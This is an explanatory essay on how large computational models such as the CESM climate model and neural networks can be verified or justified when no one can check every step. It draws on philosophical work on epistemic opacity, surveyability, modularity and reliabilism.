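# Verifying large computational models when no one can check every step

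## Computational models and what it means to verify one

A computational model is a program that calculates how a system such as the atmosphere, a protein or an oil reservoir behaves, or predicts something such as the next word of a text. Some models use equations that scientists wrote down beforehand. Others, of which neural networks are the best known, use numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, computer simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War and has since spread to fields as different as astrophysics and sociology. One run of a large model can involve more arithmetic than a person could repeat in many lifetimes, so anyone who relies on the result needs a reason to trust it other than having checked every step. What could count as a reason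 depends on which of several tasks "checking a model" refers to.

### From equations to output

The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, leads work on a climate model called the Community Earth System Model (CESM). It has separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land, sea ice, land ice and rivers, which exchange data through a central coupler. The atmosphere program is a good example to follow from start to finish.

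An atmospheric model starts from continuous equations that give the rate at which wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change at every point and instant. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere. The model can already be wrong at this stage if the equations misdescribe a process or leave it out.

A computer holds only finitely many numbers, so the modellers divide the air into a grid and time into steps. The program stores values at each grid point, works out rates of change from the neighbouring points, and moves the whole atmosphere forward one step. In the simplest scheme the rule is:

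new value = old value + (rate of change × length of the time step)

Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, use short CESM runs of nine half-hour time steps, or 4.5 simulated hours. They say the grid of such a model has around a million points. A storm simulator in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) has a finer grid of 899 × 899 × 128 points, about 100 million, spaced roughly 2 km apart horizontally. Replacing a smooth change with a series of jumps introduces discretization error, which normally shrinks as the grid spacing and time step get smaller.

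The grid can't represent anything smaller than a cell, including most clouds. Modellers approximate what is missing with parameterizations, simplified formulas that might, for example, estimate a cell's average cloudiness from its average humidity. These and related formulas can take up most of a program. For the atmospheric part of a US weather model, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) gives 42,387 lines of code for the core that moves air around the grid and 334,191 for the physics package. Modellers must also specify boundary conditions, which are assumptions about what happens at the edges of the simulated region, such as how much sunlight comes in at the top. A wrong boundary condition can spoil a run that is otherwise faultless.

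Next, programmers turn the scheme into code, which for CESM is mostly Fortran. The compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, checks the code's grammar but not its physics, so it usually won't catch a plus sign where a minus belongs or an index that is off by one. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026), which describes the translation of a 74,000-line ocean model into another programming language, ranks "silent physics errors that compile and run cleanly" as the most dangerous failures.

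The compiler alone can also change the result. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of operations matters. In the usual 16-digit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Compilers reorder and merge operations for speed. One merged instruction, the fused multiply-add, computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. *Contained Chaos* (Hammerling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports that when CESM failed a statistical test on a new supercomputer, ten or more people needed several months to trace the failure to inconsistent use of this instruction. Such differences grow. In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) changed the starting temperatures by about one part in 10¹⁴, and within a few simulated hours the change had grown as large as the errors in a weather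 service's estimate of the current atmosphere. Two CESM runs are bit-for-bit identical, agreeing in every binary digit, only if the code version, compiler, settings, starting state and hardware all match.

Errors can also occur while the program runs. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) reports a high-resolution CESM on a Chinese Sunway machine that simulates 222 days per day of computing. A defective processor among so many can return a wrong number without any warning. The default output in 2015 was about 130 atmospheric variables, saved in single precision (roughly seven digits). Someone then averages the variables, plots them and draws a conclusion, and can make a mistake at any of these steps.

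### Verification and validation

Calling any of this an error requires a specification, which is a statement of what the program should have done. Verification means establishing that the program meets its specification. Validation means establishing that the model describes its real target well enough for a stated use. In both definitions, "establishing" means giving good grounds, which may fall short of proof.

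A cooling cup of coffee shows the difference. Suppose it starts 60 degrees warmer than the room, and the specification is that the excess temperature T falls at a rate of T per hour, or dT/dt = −T. The exact answer after one hour is 60/e, or 22.07 degrees. A program that takes ten six-minute steps multiplies T by 0.9 at each step and gets 20.92. If a programming mistake makes the loop run nine times instead of ten, the program gets 23.25.

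With ten steps, the correct program misses the exact answer by 1.15 degrees and the faulty one by 1.17. With a hundred steps, the correct program gives 21.96 and the faulty one, which does only 99, gives 22.18, and each is off by 0.11. Both approach the exact answer as the steps get shorter, so someone who checked only how close the results were to it could not tell which program had the bug. Comparing the results with the recipe reveals the bug, because ten multiplications by 0.9 must yield 20.92 and the faulty program gives a different number.

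Engineers therefore split verification into two parts. Code verification checks whether the code carries out the intended recipe. Solution verification checks whether the recipe, on this grid and with this time step, comes close enough to the true solution of the equations. The correct ten-step program passes code verification but fails solution verification if an error of a degree matters. Neither check covers validation, which tests whether the equations describe the real system well enough. Real coffee also loses heat by evaporation, and even a perfect solution of dT/dt = −T would leave that out.

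The developers of CESM's next version, CESM3, ran into what looks like a validation problem of this sort. Hannay (2026), in *The path towards CESM3 and status of coupled simulations*, reports that in 30% of the development runs the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, froze over and stayed frozen, sometimes only after 100 or 200 simulated years. In the other 70%, the team could say only that the sea had not frozen yet. Hannay traces part of the trouble to a formula for how the upper ocean settles back into layers, which makes the layering stronger where the mixed upper layer is deeper. In the Labrador Sea that layer is very deep, so the simulated water stopped overturning, the heat stayed below, and ice grew on top. Switching the formula off there helped. Nothing in Hannay's account suggests a coding error. The program apparently did what the formula specifies, but the formula was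 wrong for that sea.

The definitions don't always fit practice. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held in 2009 that whether a computed solution is close enough to the true one is a purely mathematical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Eric Winsberg, rejects this view because modellers sometimes choose equations precisely so that they cancel the discretization error. In those cases, there are no independent "right equations" for the solution to approximate. This is a fair objection to treating solution verification as a separate task, but a weaker objection to code verification. If the equations and the numerical scheme are chosen together, the specification has to include the scheme, and one can still check whether the code matches it.

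### The objection that no model of nature can be verified

In a much-cited *Science* article, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) reject the whole vocabulary. They take "verify" in its root sense, to show that something is true, and argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. They give the example of a person who promises to stay home and write if it rains. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it left out other events that could affect whether the person stayed home.

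Models of nature are open in the same way. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in every grid cell. The cells may be metres or kilometres wide, but the measurements come from far smaller samples and never from every cell. Correct predictions do not prove that a model is true. That inference affirms the consequent, and several different models can fit the same data. Two errors can also cancel, often with no way for anyone to notice. Modellers also adjust their inputs until the fit is good, which makes the fit weaker evidence for the model. The article's notes cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a groundwater model's forecast with what happened later, and none of the five forecasts was accurate.

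Oreskes and colleagues argue that observation can at most confirm a model, and that confirmation comes in degrees. They add that the same is no doubt true of many biological, economic and "artificial intelligence models".

The literature did not settle on their usage. Two years later, Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists called validation essential in some papers and impossible in others. Babuška and Oden still used both words in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006). They thought that code and solutions could be verified with a high degree of confidence, and that validation was the bottleneck.

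Much of the disagreement disappears once the terms are defined. The argument about open systems concerns whether a model matches the world, which is validation as defined here. It is a good reason to validate a model for a stated use and never as true in general. Verification here means comparing a program with a specification, and Oreskes and colleagues themselves allow that the closed mathematical parts of a model, or an algorithm within a program, may be verifiable.

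Two of their points do carry over, though. Programmers often test code on simple cases with exact solutions, but the article objects that passing these tests leaves the code unverified in all the other cases, where people want to use it. The notes also mention a dispute that the philosopher James Fetzer started in 1988 by arguing that only the algorithm is a formal object. A program running on a chip is a physical process, so it can behave unexpectedly, as any other physical process can.

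### Two examples and their size

CESM is one of two examples that recur in the following sections. Baker and colleagues estimated its size at about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues put it at more than 2.5 million in 2025. It is still changing. CESM2 came out in June 2018, and CESM's *May 2026 Newsletter Issue* (2026) reported that the configuration of CESM3 was complete but that the team was still spinning up the model and had no release date to announce.

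The other example is a large neural network that produces text. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of stored numbers called parameters or weights. In training, a program sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the network a batch of examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference is the use of the trained network, normally with its parameters fixed. During inference, a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network.

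The code for all this can be short. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* compares the 376,578 lines of code in the US weather model above with the 5,417 lines in GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. What the network has learned about the atmosphere is stored in its parameters rather than in code that a person could read.

How long would it take to check a run by hand? Let a step be one addition or multiplication, and let a tireless person check one every second, day and night, which comes to about 31.6 million a year. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, estimated the work of processing four weeks of data from a ship that surveys the rock under the seabed with sound. The ship records some 5 × 10¹⁰ values, and each goes through between 100 and 1,000 operations. Hatton rounds the total to 10¹⁴. Checking them takes about 3 million years. (The product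 is strictly between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹³, so 160,000 to 1.6 million years would be closer, which helps nobody.)

We can estimate the network's operations by counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter. If it uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token, one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which would take about 6,300 years to check at one operation per second. Five hundred tokens, about a page of text, take 10¹⁴ operations, the same number as Hatton's month at sea.

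How long a person would need to check every step of a CESM run depends heavily on what counts as a step. A climate-scale run can easily take hundreds of thousands of core-hours (one processor core working for one hour). Assuming a modest billion operations per core per second, 100,000 core-hours come to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take 11 billion years to check at one per second. If a step is instead one update of one grid point, then 400 simulated years, the traditional length of a test run, on a million points make 7 × 10¹² steps, which would take some 220,000 years at the same rate. Just reading the program, at a minute per line and 2,000 working hours a year, would take about 21 years, though this depends on what counts as a line. Hatton complains in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that published counts rarely make clear whether they include comments.

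## Whether a person could check every step

Figures like these invite a short argument:

1. A run of a large model has more steps than a person can check.
2. A result is justified only if someone has checked the steps that led to it.
3. So the result of a large run is unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Philosophers have mostly disputed premise 2. As Beisbart notes in *Opacity thought through* (2021), few dispute that simulations are opaque, and many argue that simulations can produce knowledge anyway. Premise 1 is plainly true if checking a step means redoing it by hand, but people have other ways to check a long computation, some of which cover millions of steps at once.

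### Opacity and the size of a step

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave premise 1 its best-known form. In a 2004 book, he called simulations epistemically opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of their steps. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, then defined two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X doesn't know some epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all these elements.

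San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can disappear as a person learns more. A program that confuses a new student may make sense to the same student a few months later, and may have been clear all along to the person who wrote it. Essential opacity remains however much the person studies.

Humphreys thinks that simulations are essentially opaque to human beings and that, in practice, no group could reproduce most of them. Groups of people used to do large computations. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, describes the mathematical tables that Prony's human computers produced during the French Revolution. Each person did a small part without needing to understand the rest, and a master mathematician could in principle check the whole.

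Checking every step of a 100,000 core-hour run of CESM, a climate model, would take one person 11 billion years at one operation per second. Everyone alive, working together day and night, could finish in about a year and a half. So the obstacle is practical, and Humphreys is right to say "in practice". The check would also be unreliable. If each person made one mistake per million operations, it would contain 360 billion mistakes.

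Beisbart instead objects that Humphreys never says which elements are relevant. Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which has simulated 400 years in half-hour steps. One could describe such a run as a single computation, 400 yearly states, 7 million steps or trillions of separate operations.

If the steps are large, they seem relevant, but a scientist can know them all. For example, 400 yearly temperatures fit on one graph. If the steps are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. People use microscopes without following every ray of light. Either way, the run isn't opaque on Humphreys's definition.

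### Surveyability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, repair the definition by treating a run as an argument from a starting state and some equations to a result. The relevant elements are then the steps of the justification, and the run is opaque to X if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of them. X lacks access if, for example, the machine discards intermediate values faster than anyone can read them. Surveying means checking each value against the rules, which someone still has to do even if every value is on file.

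The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976, 124 years after Guthrie posed the problem. They listed more than 1,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They needed a computer to show that such a map can't contain any of them.

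In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and concluded that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was not. Paul Teller objected a year later that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, but with a computer's help. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace philosophers' later dispute over whether such a computation is a proof or an experiment. Humphreys regards the early quarrel over the meaning of "proof" as a distraction.

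Premise 1 is false by Teller's standard, because a person can check a trillion steps with a computer. This is a reasonable way to use the word "survey", and mathematicians have since gone further by having proof checkers verify formal versions of the proof. But people must then rely on a second program and the machine that runs it, which someone who doubts the first computation can also doubt. The three-line argument is more interesting if "check" means checking by hand, as Tymoczko meant it.

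Durán and Formanek define a surveyable justification as one that is finite in length and that someone can check in finite time. Taken literally, this definition would count every run that stops as surveyable. They add that the amount of "finitude" depends on the agent, so for a person the limit has to be something like a working life.

With that limit in place, the new definition escapes Beisbart's dilemma, because the total work stays the same however one divides the run into steps. To check a time step by hand, someone has to redo it at every grid point. On a grid of a million points, at one point per second, this takes 11.6 days, so seven million time steps take 220,000 years. Counting grid-point updates directly gives the same total. Allowing only one second per time step would give 81 days, but that leaves out the work at each grid point.

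### Checking without understanding

Beisbart finds even the repaired definition too narrow. By that definition, the problem is only that nobody can verify a simulation by hand, which modellers have always known and is why they run tests. The definition also leaves out understanding. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist Susan" who has checked every computation in a run. HadCM3 once projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Susan could confirm every operation behind that number and still not know what a different cloud formula would have given, or what change to the model would have produced 0.32 metres.

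Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. Knowing why is usually easier than understanding why. To know why, a scientist needs to know the starting state, the model's equations and that the program solves them well enough. To understand why, the scientist must also be able to work out what would happen if something were a little different. In the Game of Life, for instance, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. The rules are easy to learn, but it is very hard to see why a particular pattern arose.

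Scientists do change the formula and run the program again, but Beisbart says this is slow and expensive. A low-resolution HadCM3 needed about four hours on one processor to simulate a month. At that rate, answering one question with a 400-year rerun takes more than two years.

This account seems to explain better than its rivals why simulations frustrate the people who use them, but it doesn't support premise 1. Susan has checked every step, so she has whatever justification checking can give, whether or not she understands why the sea rose. The sceptical argument is about whether a result is correct. Understanding matters to that indirectly because, as Beisbart notes, people who know why an outcome arose can find bugs more easily.

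### Checking a rule once

Durán and Formanek concede that someone who already knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may take its output as justified without checking its internal steps every time. So a program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to a person who knows the hardware, even though it sets off a great many events in the chip.

The same goes for repeated steps. The program for the cooling coffee multiplied the temperature by 0.9 ten times. A reader who checks that line and confirms that the loop runs ten times has checked all ten steps, and checking ten million would take no longer. Similarly, to prove a claim about every whole number by induction, mathematicians show that it holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. For a program, the reader also has to assume that the processor carries out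 the line correctly each time.

The program's text is then the main thing people need to check by hand. One person would need about 21 years to read CESM's text, so 50 readers could finish in five months. But someone can read a line without knowing whether it is right. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), a climate model combines knowledge from dozens of specialities, and nobody knows in full how every part of it works. The readers would have to divide the program among themselves, which works only if each piece can be understood separately.

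Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that a person can check a well-designed program one part at a time. Its designers split it into modules, each with a stated task and a limited connection to the rest, so checking one module requires knowing only what the others are supposed to deliver. Tracing every route through the whole program is, in Newman's words, "an impossible feat, but unnecessary in well architected software". On this view, a large program is opaque when its builders neglected good practice, not simply because it is large.

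Durán and Formanek reply that good practice also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide a module's details from its users. That is true, but the module's owner can still open it and check those details, and other people can rely on the owner much as they rely on the half-adder. As premise 1 says, no single person has then checked everything, but a team may have. If premise 2 requires only that someone has checked each step, the team's checks would be enough.

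### Three hundred branches

The most serious mathematical objection to checking a program piece by piece comes from branching. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, count the paths that a run can take. An instruction such as "if the mass is below 10, skip to line 100" creates two paths. If a second such instruction can go either way regardless of the first, there are four paths, and n independent instructions of this kind give 2ⁿ.

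Symons and Horner assume one such branch per ten lines of code. A 1,000-line program then has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰, and testing one per second would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe. They estimate that the largest program anyone can test completely has about 300 lines, and so 2³⁰ paths. They give 2³⁰ as roughly 10⁸, but it is just over 10⁹, so testing one path per second would take 34 years, not the five to ten they allow. Correcting this error lowers the limit only slightly, to about 280 lines.

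Assuming one branch for every ten lines of code, a 3,000-line program has 300 branches and therefore 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even a machine that tested a billion billion paths per second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to test them all.

But does anyone need to test every path? Suppose that what the program does at one branch never affects whether it does the right thing at another. It is then enough to see each branch go both ways. If errors can also arise from two branches acting together, the tests have to cover every pair, and so on:

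| What the tests cover | Combinations for 300 branches | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each branch, both ways | 600 | 10 minutes |
| Every pair of branches, all 4 ways | 179,400 | 2 days |
| Every set of 3 branches, all 8 ways | 35.6 million | 1.1 years |
| Every path | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁸² years |

Each run goes through many branches and covers many of these combinations at once, so the real times for the first three rows would be shorter. NIST, the US standards institute, describes structured testing, in which testers choose a basic set of paths that together cover all the branches. For 300 two-way branches, the set has 301 paths.

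Newman's disagreement with Symons and Horner is about how many parts of a program may have to interact to produce an error. People can check the program if the number is two or three, but not if any combination of 300 parts might hide an error that no smaller combination reveals. Symons and Horner show that the number of paths is enormous, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that errors depend on such large combinations.

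The path count can be a poor guide to how hard a program is to check. If a program forms a cloud wherever the humidity passes some threshold, and applies that rule at a million grid points, it has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible routes through a single time step, yet a competent reader can check the rule in a minute. A program with a low path count can also be hard to check. Symons and Horner give Newton's theory of motion a path count of one because it contains no branches. A neural network built only from smooth functions would also score one, because it puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, but large networks are harder to follow than Newton's theory.

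Symons and Horner also argue that random sampling can't substitute for checking every path. By their formula, the sample needed to test whether errors follow a normal distribution grows exponentially with the number of paths. Their conclusion seems too strong. A tester who can recognise failures can estimate how often a program fails in ordinary use by drawing a few thousand typical inputs and counting the failures. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the number of paths. But sampling can't rule out an error on a path that hardly ever occurs.

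In some programs, a single untested path can matter a great deal. Symons and Horner give the example of pacemakers, where one such path might send the heart into fibrillation. They report that designers give typical pacemaker software very few paths for this reason, though some experimental pacemakers that people can control over the internet are far more complex. Pacemakers support Newman's side, since they show that designers can make a program checkable if they decide to early enough.

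### Whether climate models come apart into modules

Climate models are much harder to design like this. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that the modularity of climate models is "fuzzy". The parts of a climate model exchange data throughout a run, so the model's behaviour comes from how the parts interact and "not the interaction of the results of the modules". Developers also build and test each new part alongside the existing ones.

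Some of those parts are kludges, clumsy pieces of code added because they improved the model's performance at the time. A kludge becomes difficult to remove once later parts depend on it. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, and they conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to tell how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures.

The evidence comes largely from projects in which many groups run their models under the same conditions and compare the results. One project for atmospheric models began in 1989. Its organisers hoped to trace each model's weaknesses to particular parts, but their 1998 review still reported unexplained errors.

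O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, offers another explanation for this. The project compared models from 31 groups. The models differed in countless ways, and each group knew mainly its own model. Even if every group had understood its model perfectly, it would have been hard to say why two models disagreed.

O'Loughlin also describes cases where scientists did find the source of a model's error. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues looked at the ocean heat transport that 15 atmospheric models implied. In some of them, heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong way. The team suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, and when they corrected the clouds' effect on radiation with observed values, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way.

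More recently, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model's surface was too warm when they fed it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the part that produces clouds. Hannay's diagnosis of the frozen Labrador Sea is similar.

A holist can always reply that the cloud code went wrong only in combination with everything else. As O'Loughlin points out, that reply would work against any diagnosis, and Lenhard and Winsberg can hardly intend that, since they appeal to the scientific record themselves. "Extremely difficult" fits the record better than "impossible", since diagnosis did find one suspected source of error, though it took three hundred runs of a climate model.

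Lenhard and Winsberg's argument also falls short of refuting Newman. They are mostly concerned with why a model's climate differs from the observed one or from another model's, which is largely a matter of validation. Verifying a module only requires comparing it with its own specification. A programmer can confirm that the cloud code computes the stated formula without knowing how much that formula contributes to a warm bias. Kludges are the exception, because if the only justification for a piece of code is that it makes the whole model fit better, the code has no specification of its own and nobody can check it separately.

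### What the defect counts show

Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, used bug reports and code histories to measure the defect density of three leading climate models. Defect density is the number of problems that developers fixed divided by the amount of code. All three models had very low densities compared with well-known open-source programs of similar size, although one might expect the code to be full of mistakes if fuzzy modularity made it uncheckable.

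They also report that developers can often run the atmosphere, ocean or land component alone. At one major modelling centre, a few code owners control changes to their components, and each change must pass a review before it is added. So modellers practise something like the checking that Newman recommends.

Shape of Code's *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) accepts the counts but draws the opposite conclusion, because developers can report few defects simply by not looking very hard. Suppose they have fixed one defect per 1,000 lines in a program of 2.5 million lines. About 280 defects remain if they found 90% of the total, and 22,500 remain if they found 10%, even though the recorded density is the same. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

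Defects are also unusually hard to notice in climate code. Pipitone and Easterbrook explain that an error can go unnoticed because everyone expects an approximate model to be somewhat inaccurate, as happened with the missing step in the coffee example. In an earlier blog post about Pipitone's thesis, Easterbrook wrote that the defect densities were in the range that industry regards as good, but that this might well be meaningless because the usual measures of software quality don't suit large simulations. The counts are therefore weak evidence against the idea that modellers are overwhelmed by bugs they can't locate, and they don't show how many errors remain undiscovered.

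### How correct modules make a wrong whole

Even if a team checked every module perfectly, the complete program could still be wrong. The simplest cause is a mismatch between modules that each meet their own specification. Suppose the atmosphere code outputs rainfall in millimetres per half-hour step, but the land code takes its input in millimetres per hour. If 2 millimetres fall in half an hour, the land code should receive 4 but receives 2, so half the water is lost.

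Other faults remain even when the units agree. For example, one module might simulate a body of air at 10 degrees and another a body of water at 20 degrees, with equal heat capacities. If the two stay in contact, both should settle at 15 degrees. The modules exchange temperatures at regular intervals. Between exchanges, each module holds the other's temperature fixed and correctly calculates how far its own body warms or cools towards it.

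If the intervals are short enough that each body closes a quarter of the gap, the temperatures go to 12.5 and 17.5, then to 13.75 and 16.25, and on towards 15. If the intervals are long enough for each body to reach the other's old temperature, the air goes to 20 and the water to 10, and they swap again at every exchange for as long as the program runs. Neither module contains a mistake, and the total heat is right at every exchange. The error comes from assuming that the other body stays at a fixed temperature, which is harmless over a short interval but badly wrong over a long one.

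HadCM3's atmosphere and ocean exchange data once per simulated day. The real ocean holds far too much heat to flip like the water in this example, but somebody still has to choose the interval, and testing the ocean code or the atmosphere code alone would not reveal a bad choice. To catch the fault, a checker needs a specification for the pair, such as "the gap must shrink at every exchange". In general, correct modules form a correct program only if each module's assumptions hold for the data it receives from the others, and people have to check this separately.

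CESM's six components could form 15 pairs. Its central coupler reduces the direct connections to six, so there are fewer places where units can fail to match. But a change in the sea ice can still affect the land through the atmosphere.

Errors that cross module boundaries also last longer. Newman cites a study of a large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. Newman rightly uses this to argue for designing the boundaries well. It also means that a team that checks a model module by module will tend to miss its most persistent errors, unless someone has written down what the modules should do together.

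## Whether an unchecked result can still be justified

According to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, a result is justified only if someone has checked the steps that led to it. This fails as a general rule. A person who checks a multiplication by hand relies on eyesight, memory and skill at arithmetic, and nobody has checked the steps by which a brain produces these. If premise 2 applies to brains, checking by hand justifies nothing. If it doesn't, its defenders have to explain why brains are exempt and computers are not. The fact that people's arithmetic is usually right doesn't explain this, because computers' arithmetic is usually right too.

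### Process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory of justification called process reliabilism in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing things in good light is such a process, but guessing isn't. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. For example, someone who sees a bus coming can be justified in believing that it is coming without knowing how eyes work.

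One correct result does not show that a model is reliable, because it could be luck. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine, in an example that Durán and Formanek quote. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck is no reason to expect another.

If Goldman is right, premise 2 is false. But suppose two people buy thermometers from the same stall and neither tests them. One thermometer is accurate and the other isn't. Process reliabilism has the uncomfortable consequence that only the owner of the accurate one is justified in believing its readings, although both owners have exactly the same evidence. This is little help to a modeller deciding whether to publish a result, because the modeller doesn't know which owner they resemble.

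### Computational reliabilism and its four sources

Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's theory to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers don't have to check the run, but unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require them to give reasons if they claim that a method for vouching for it is reliable.

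Schelling's model of segregation simulates people who move house depending on who their neighbours are. A program first has to place them at random. If its random-number generator isn't really random, nobody should trust the result, so the researchers need a reason to trust the generator, and then a reason to trust whatever test they used on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. That is a real gap, but people who check results by hand have it too, since they eventually have to trust their own arithmetic.

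The reasons come from four sources. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest, because these methods rest on mathematics and measurement. Computational reliabilism still allows inspection, since verification can include reading code, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect everything.

Robustness analysis is meant to help where theory can't deliver the precision a model needs. Researchers build several models with different structures, look for a shared result, and then identify the common assumptions that produce it. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individuals and their contacts, and the other simulated whole populations linked by travel. The two produced very similar peak times. The epidemic reached a larger share of the population in the second simulation, by 5%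 to 10%, which Ajelli and colleagues attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement makes it less likely that the timing is an accident of one model's design, though how much less depends on how independent the models are.

A technique's history of successes and failures is further evidence of its reliability. If numerical schemes have worked in many earlier programs, there is some reason to trust a new model built from them. Durán and Formanek warn that this history can mislead people who take a method from one field into a completely different one.

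The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a model's assumptions and decide which results look plausible. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts are also poor at catching errors that leave the output within the expected range. An expert on coffee would probably accept the faulty cooling program's 23.25 degrees as readily as the correct 20.92.

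Durán and Formanek rank the sources of justification but offer no way to measure how much each contributes. They say that the justification of climate simulations comes largely from expert knowledge, because data for validation are scarce. So much of the justification for a model like CESM comes from expert knowledge, the source they trust least.

### Trust in instruments and in testimony

Some philosophers think that requiring reasons for every belief is too strict. People believe a stranger who tells them the time, without first establishing that strangers are reliable about it. Philosophers call this kind of permission to believe an entitlement. A person can have an entitlement without being able to state the grounds for it, and keeps it until a reason for doubt turns up.

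Barberousse and Vorms (2014), in *About the warrants of computer-based empirical knowledge*, use entitlement to work out when empirical science can rely on simulations. They compare a computer to a shop's till. The clerk enters the prices and believes the total without adding it up again, and the manager may be entitled to rely on the company that supplies the tills. Neither has checked the steps, but it would be odd to call either unreasonable.

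Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reply that the norms of scientific investigation differ from those of everyday life. They argue that trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and that without these a simulation is little more than speculation. Trusting the theory behind an instrument isn't enough, since an astronomer can accept the laws of optics and still doubt a particular telescope.

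A microscope's owner can test it on something whose size is already known, but nobody can test a climate model's projection for 2100 against the known climate of that year. People are tempted to compare simulations with instruments partly because their output looks similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modellers often display their results in the style of an instrument's, as if the program were measuring air pressure or ocean currents.

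The till example seems to support Symons and Alvarado more than the people who proposed it intended. Clerks can trust a till because shops have used tills for generations, customers complain when the total is wrong, and someone counts the cash in the evening. A new version of a large model has no such history. Still, the two sides may be describing different people. A farmer who reads a weather forecast is in the clerk's position and can reasonably rely on the forecasters. The people who built the forecasting model are in the position of the company that makes the tills, where someone has to have tested the product.

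### Which runs fix the rate

A reliable process is usually right, so we need a set of cases in which to count how often it is right. Suppose a model predicts whether a winter's rain will fill a reservoir. It was right in 990 of 1,000 past cases, all from regions with mild, wet winters. If future cases are like these, its long-run failure rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.

But suppose that 40 of the 1,000 cases were droughts, and that all ten failures were among them. The model was then right in all 960 ordinary cases but in only 75% of the droughts. For a new prediction about a drought year, most people would use the 75% rate instead of the overall 99%, because the droughts resemble the new case more closely. But it is hard to know how far to narrow the class. One could narrow it to droughts in small valleys, then to those that follow a dry autumn, and eventually to this one prediction,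 which has an unknown rate of either 0% or 100%.

Process reliabilism has no agreed solution to the reference class problem, which is how to choose the range of cases over which to measure reliability. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that reliabilists need a method of determining this range. In practice, researchers often choose a class by asking which differences between cases could affect the result. That is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of how the model works.

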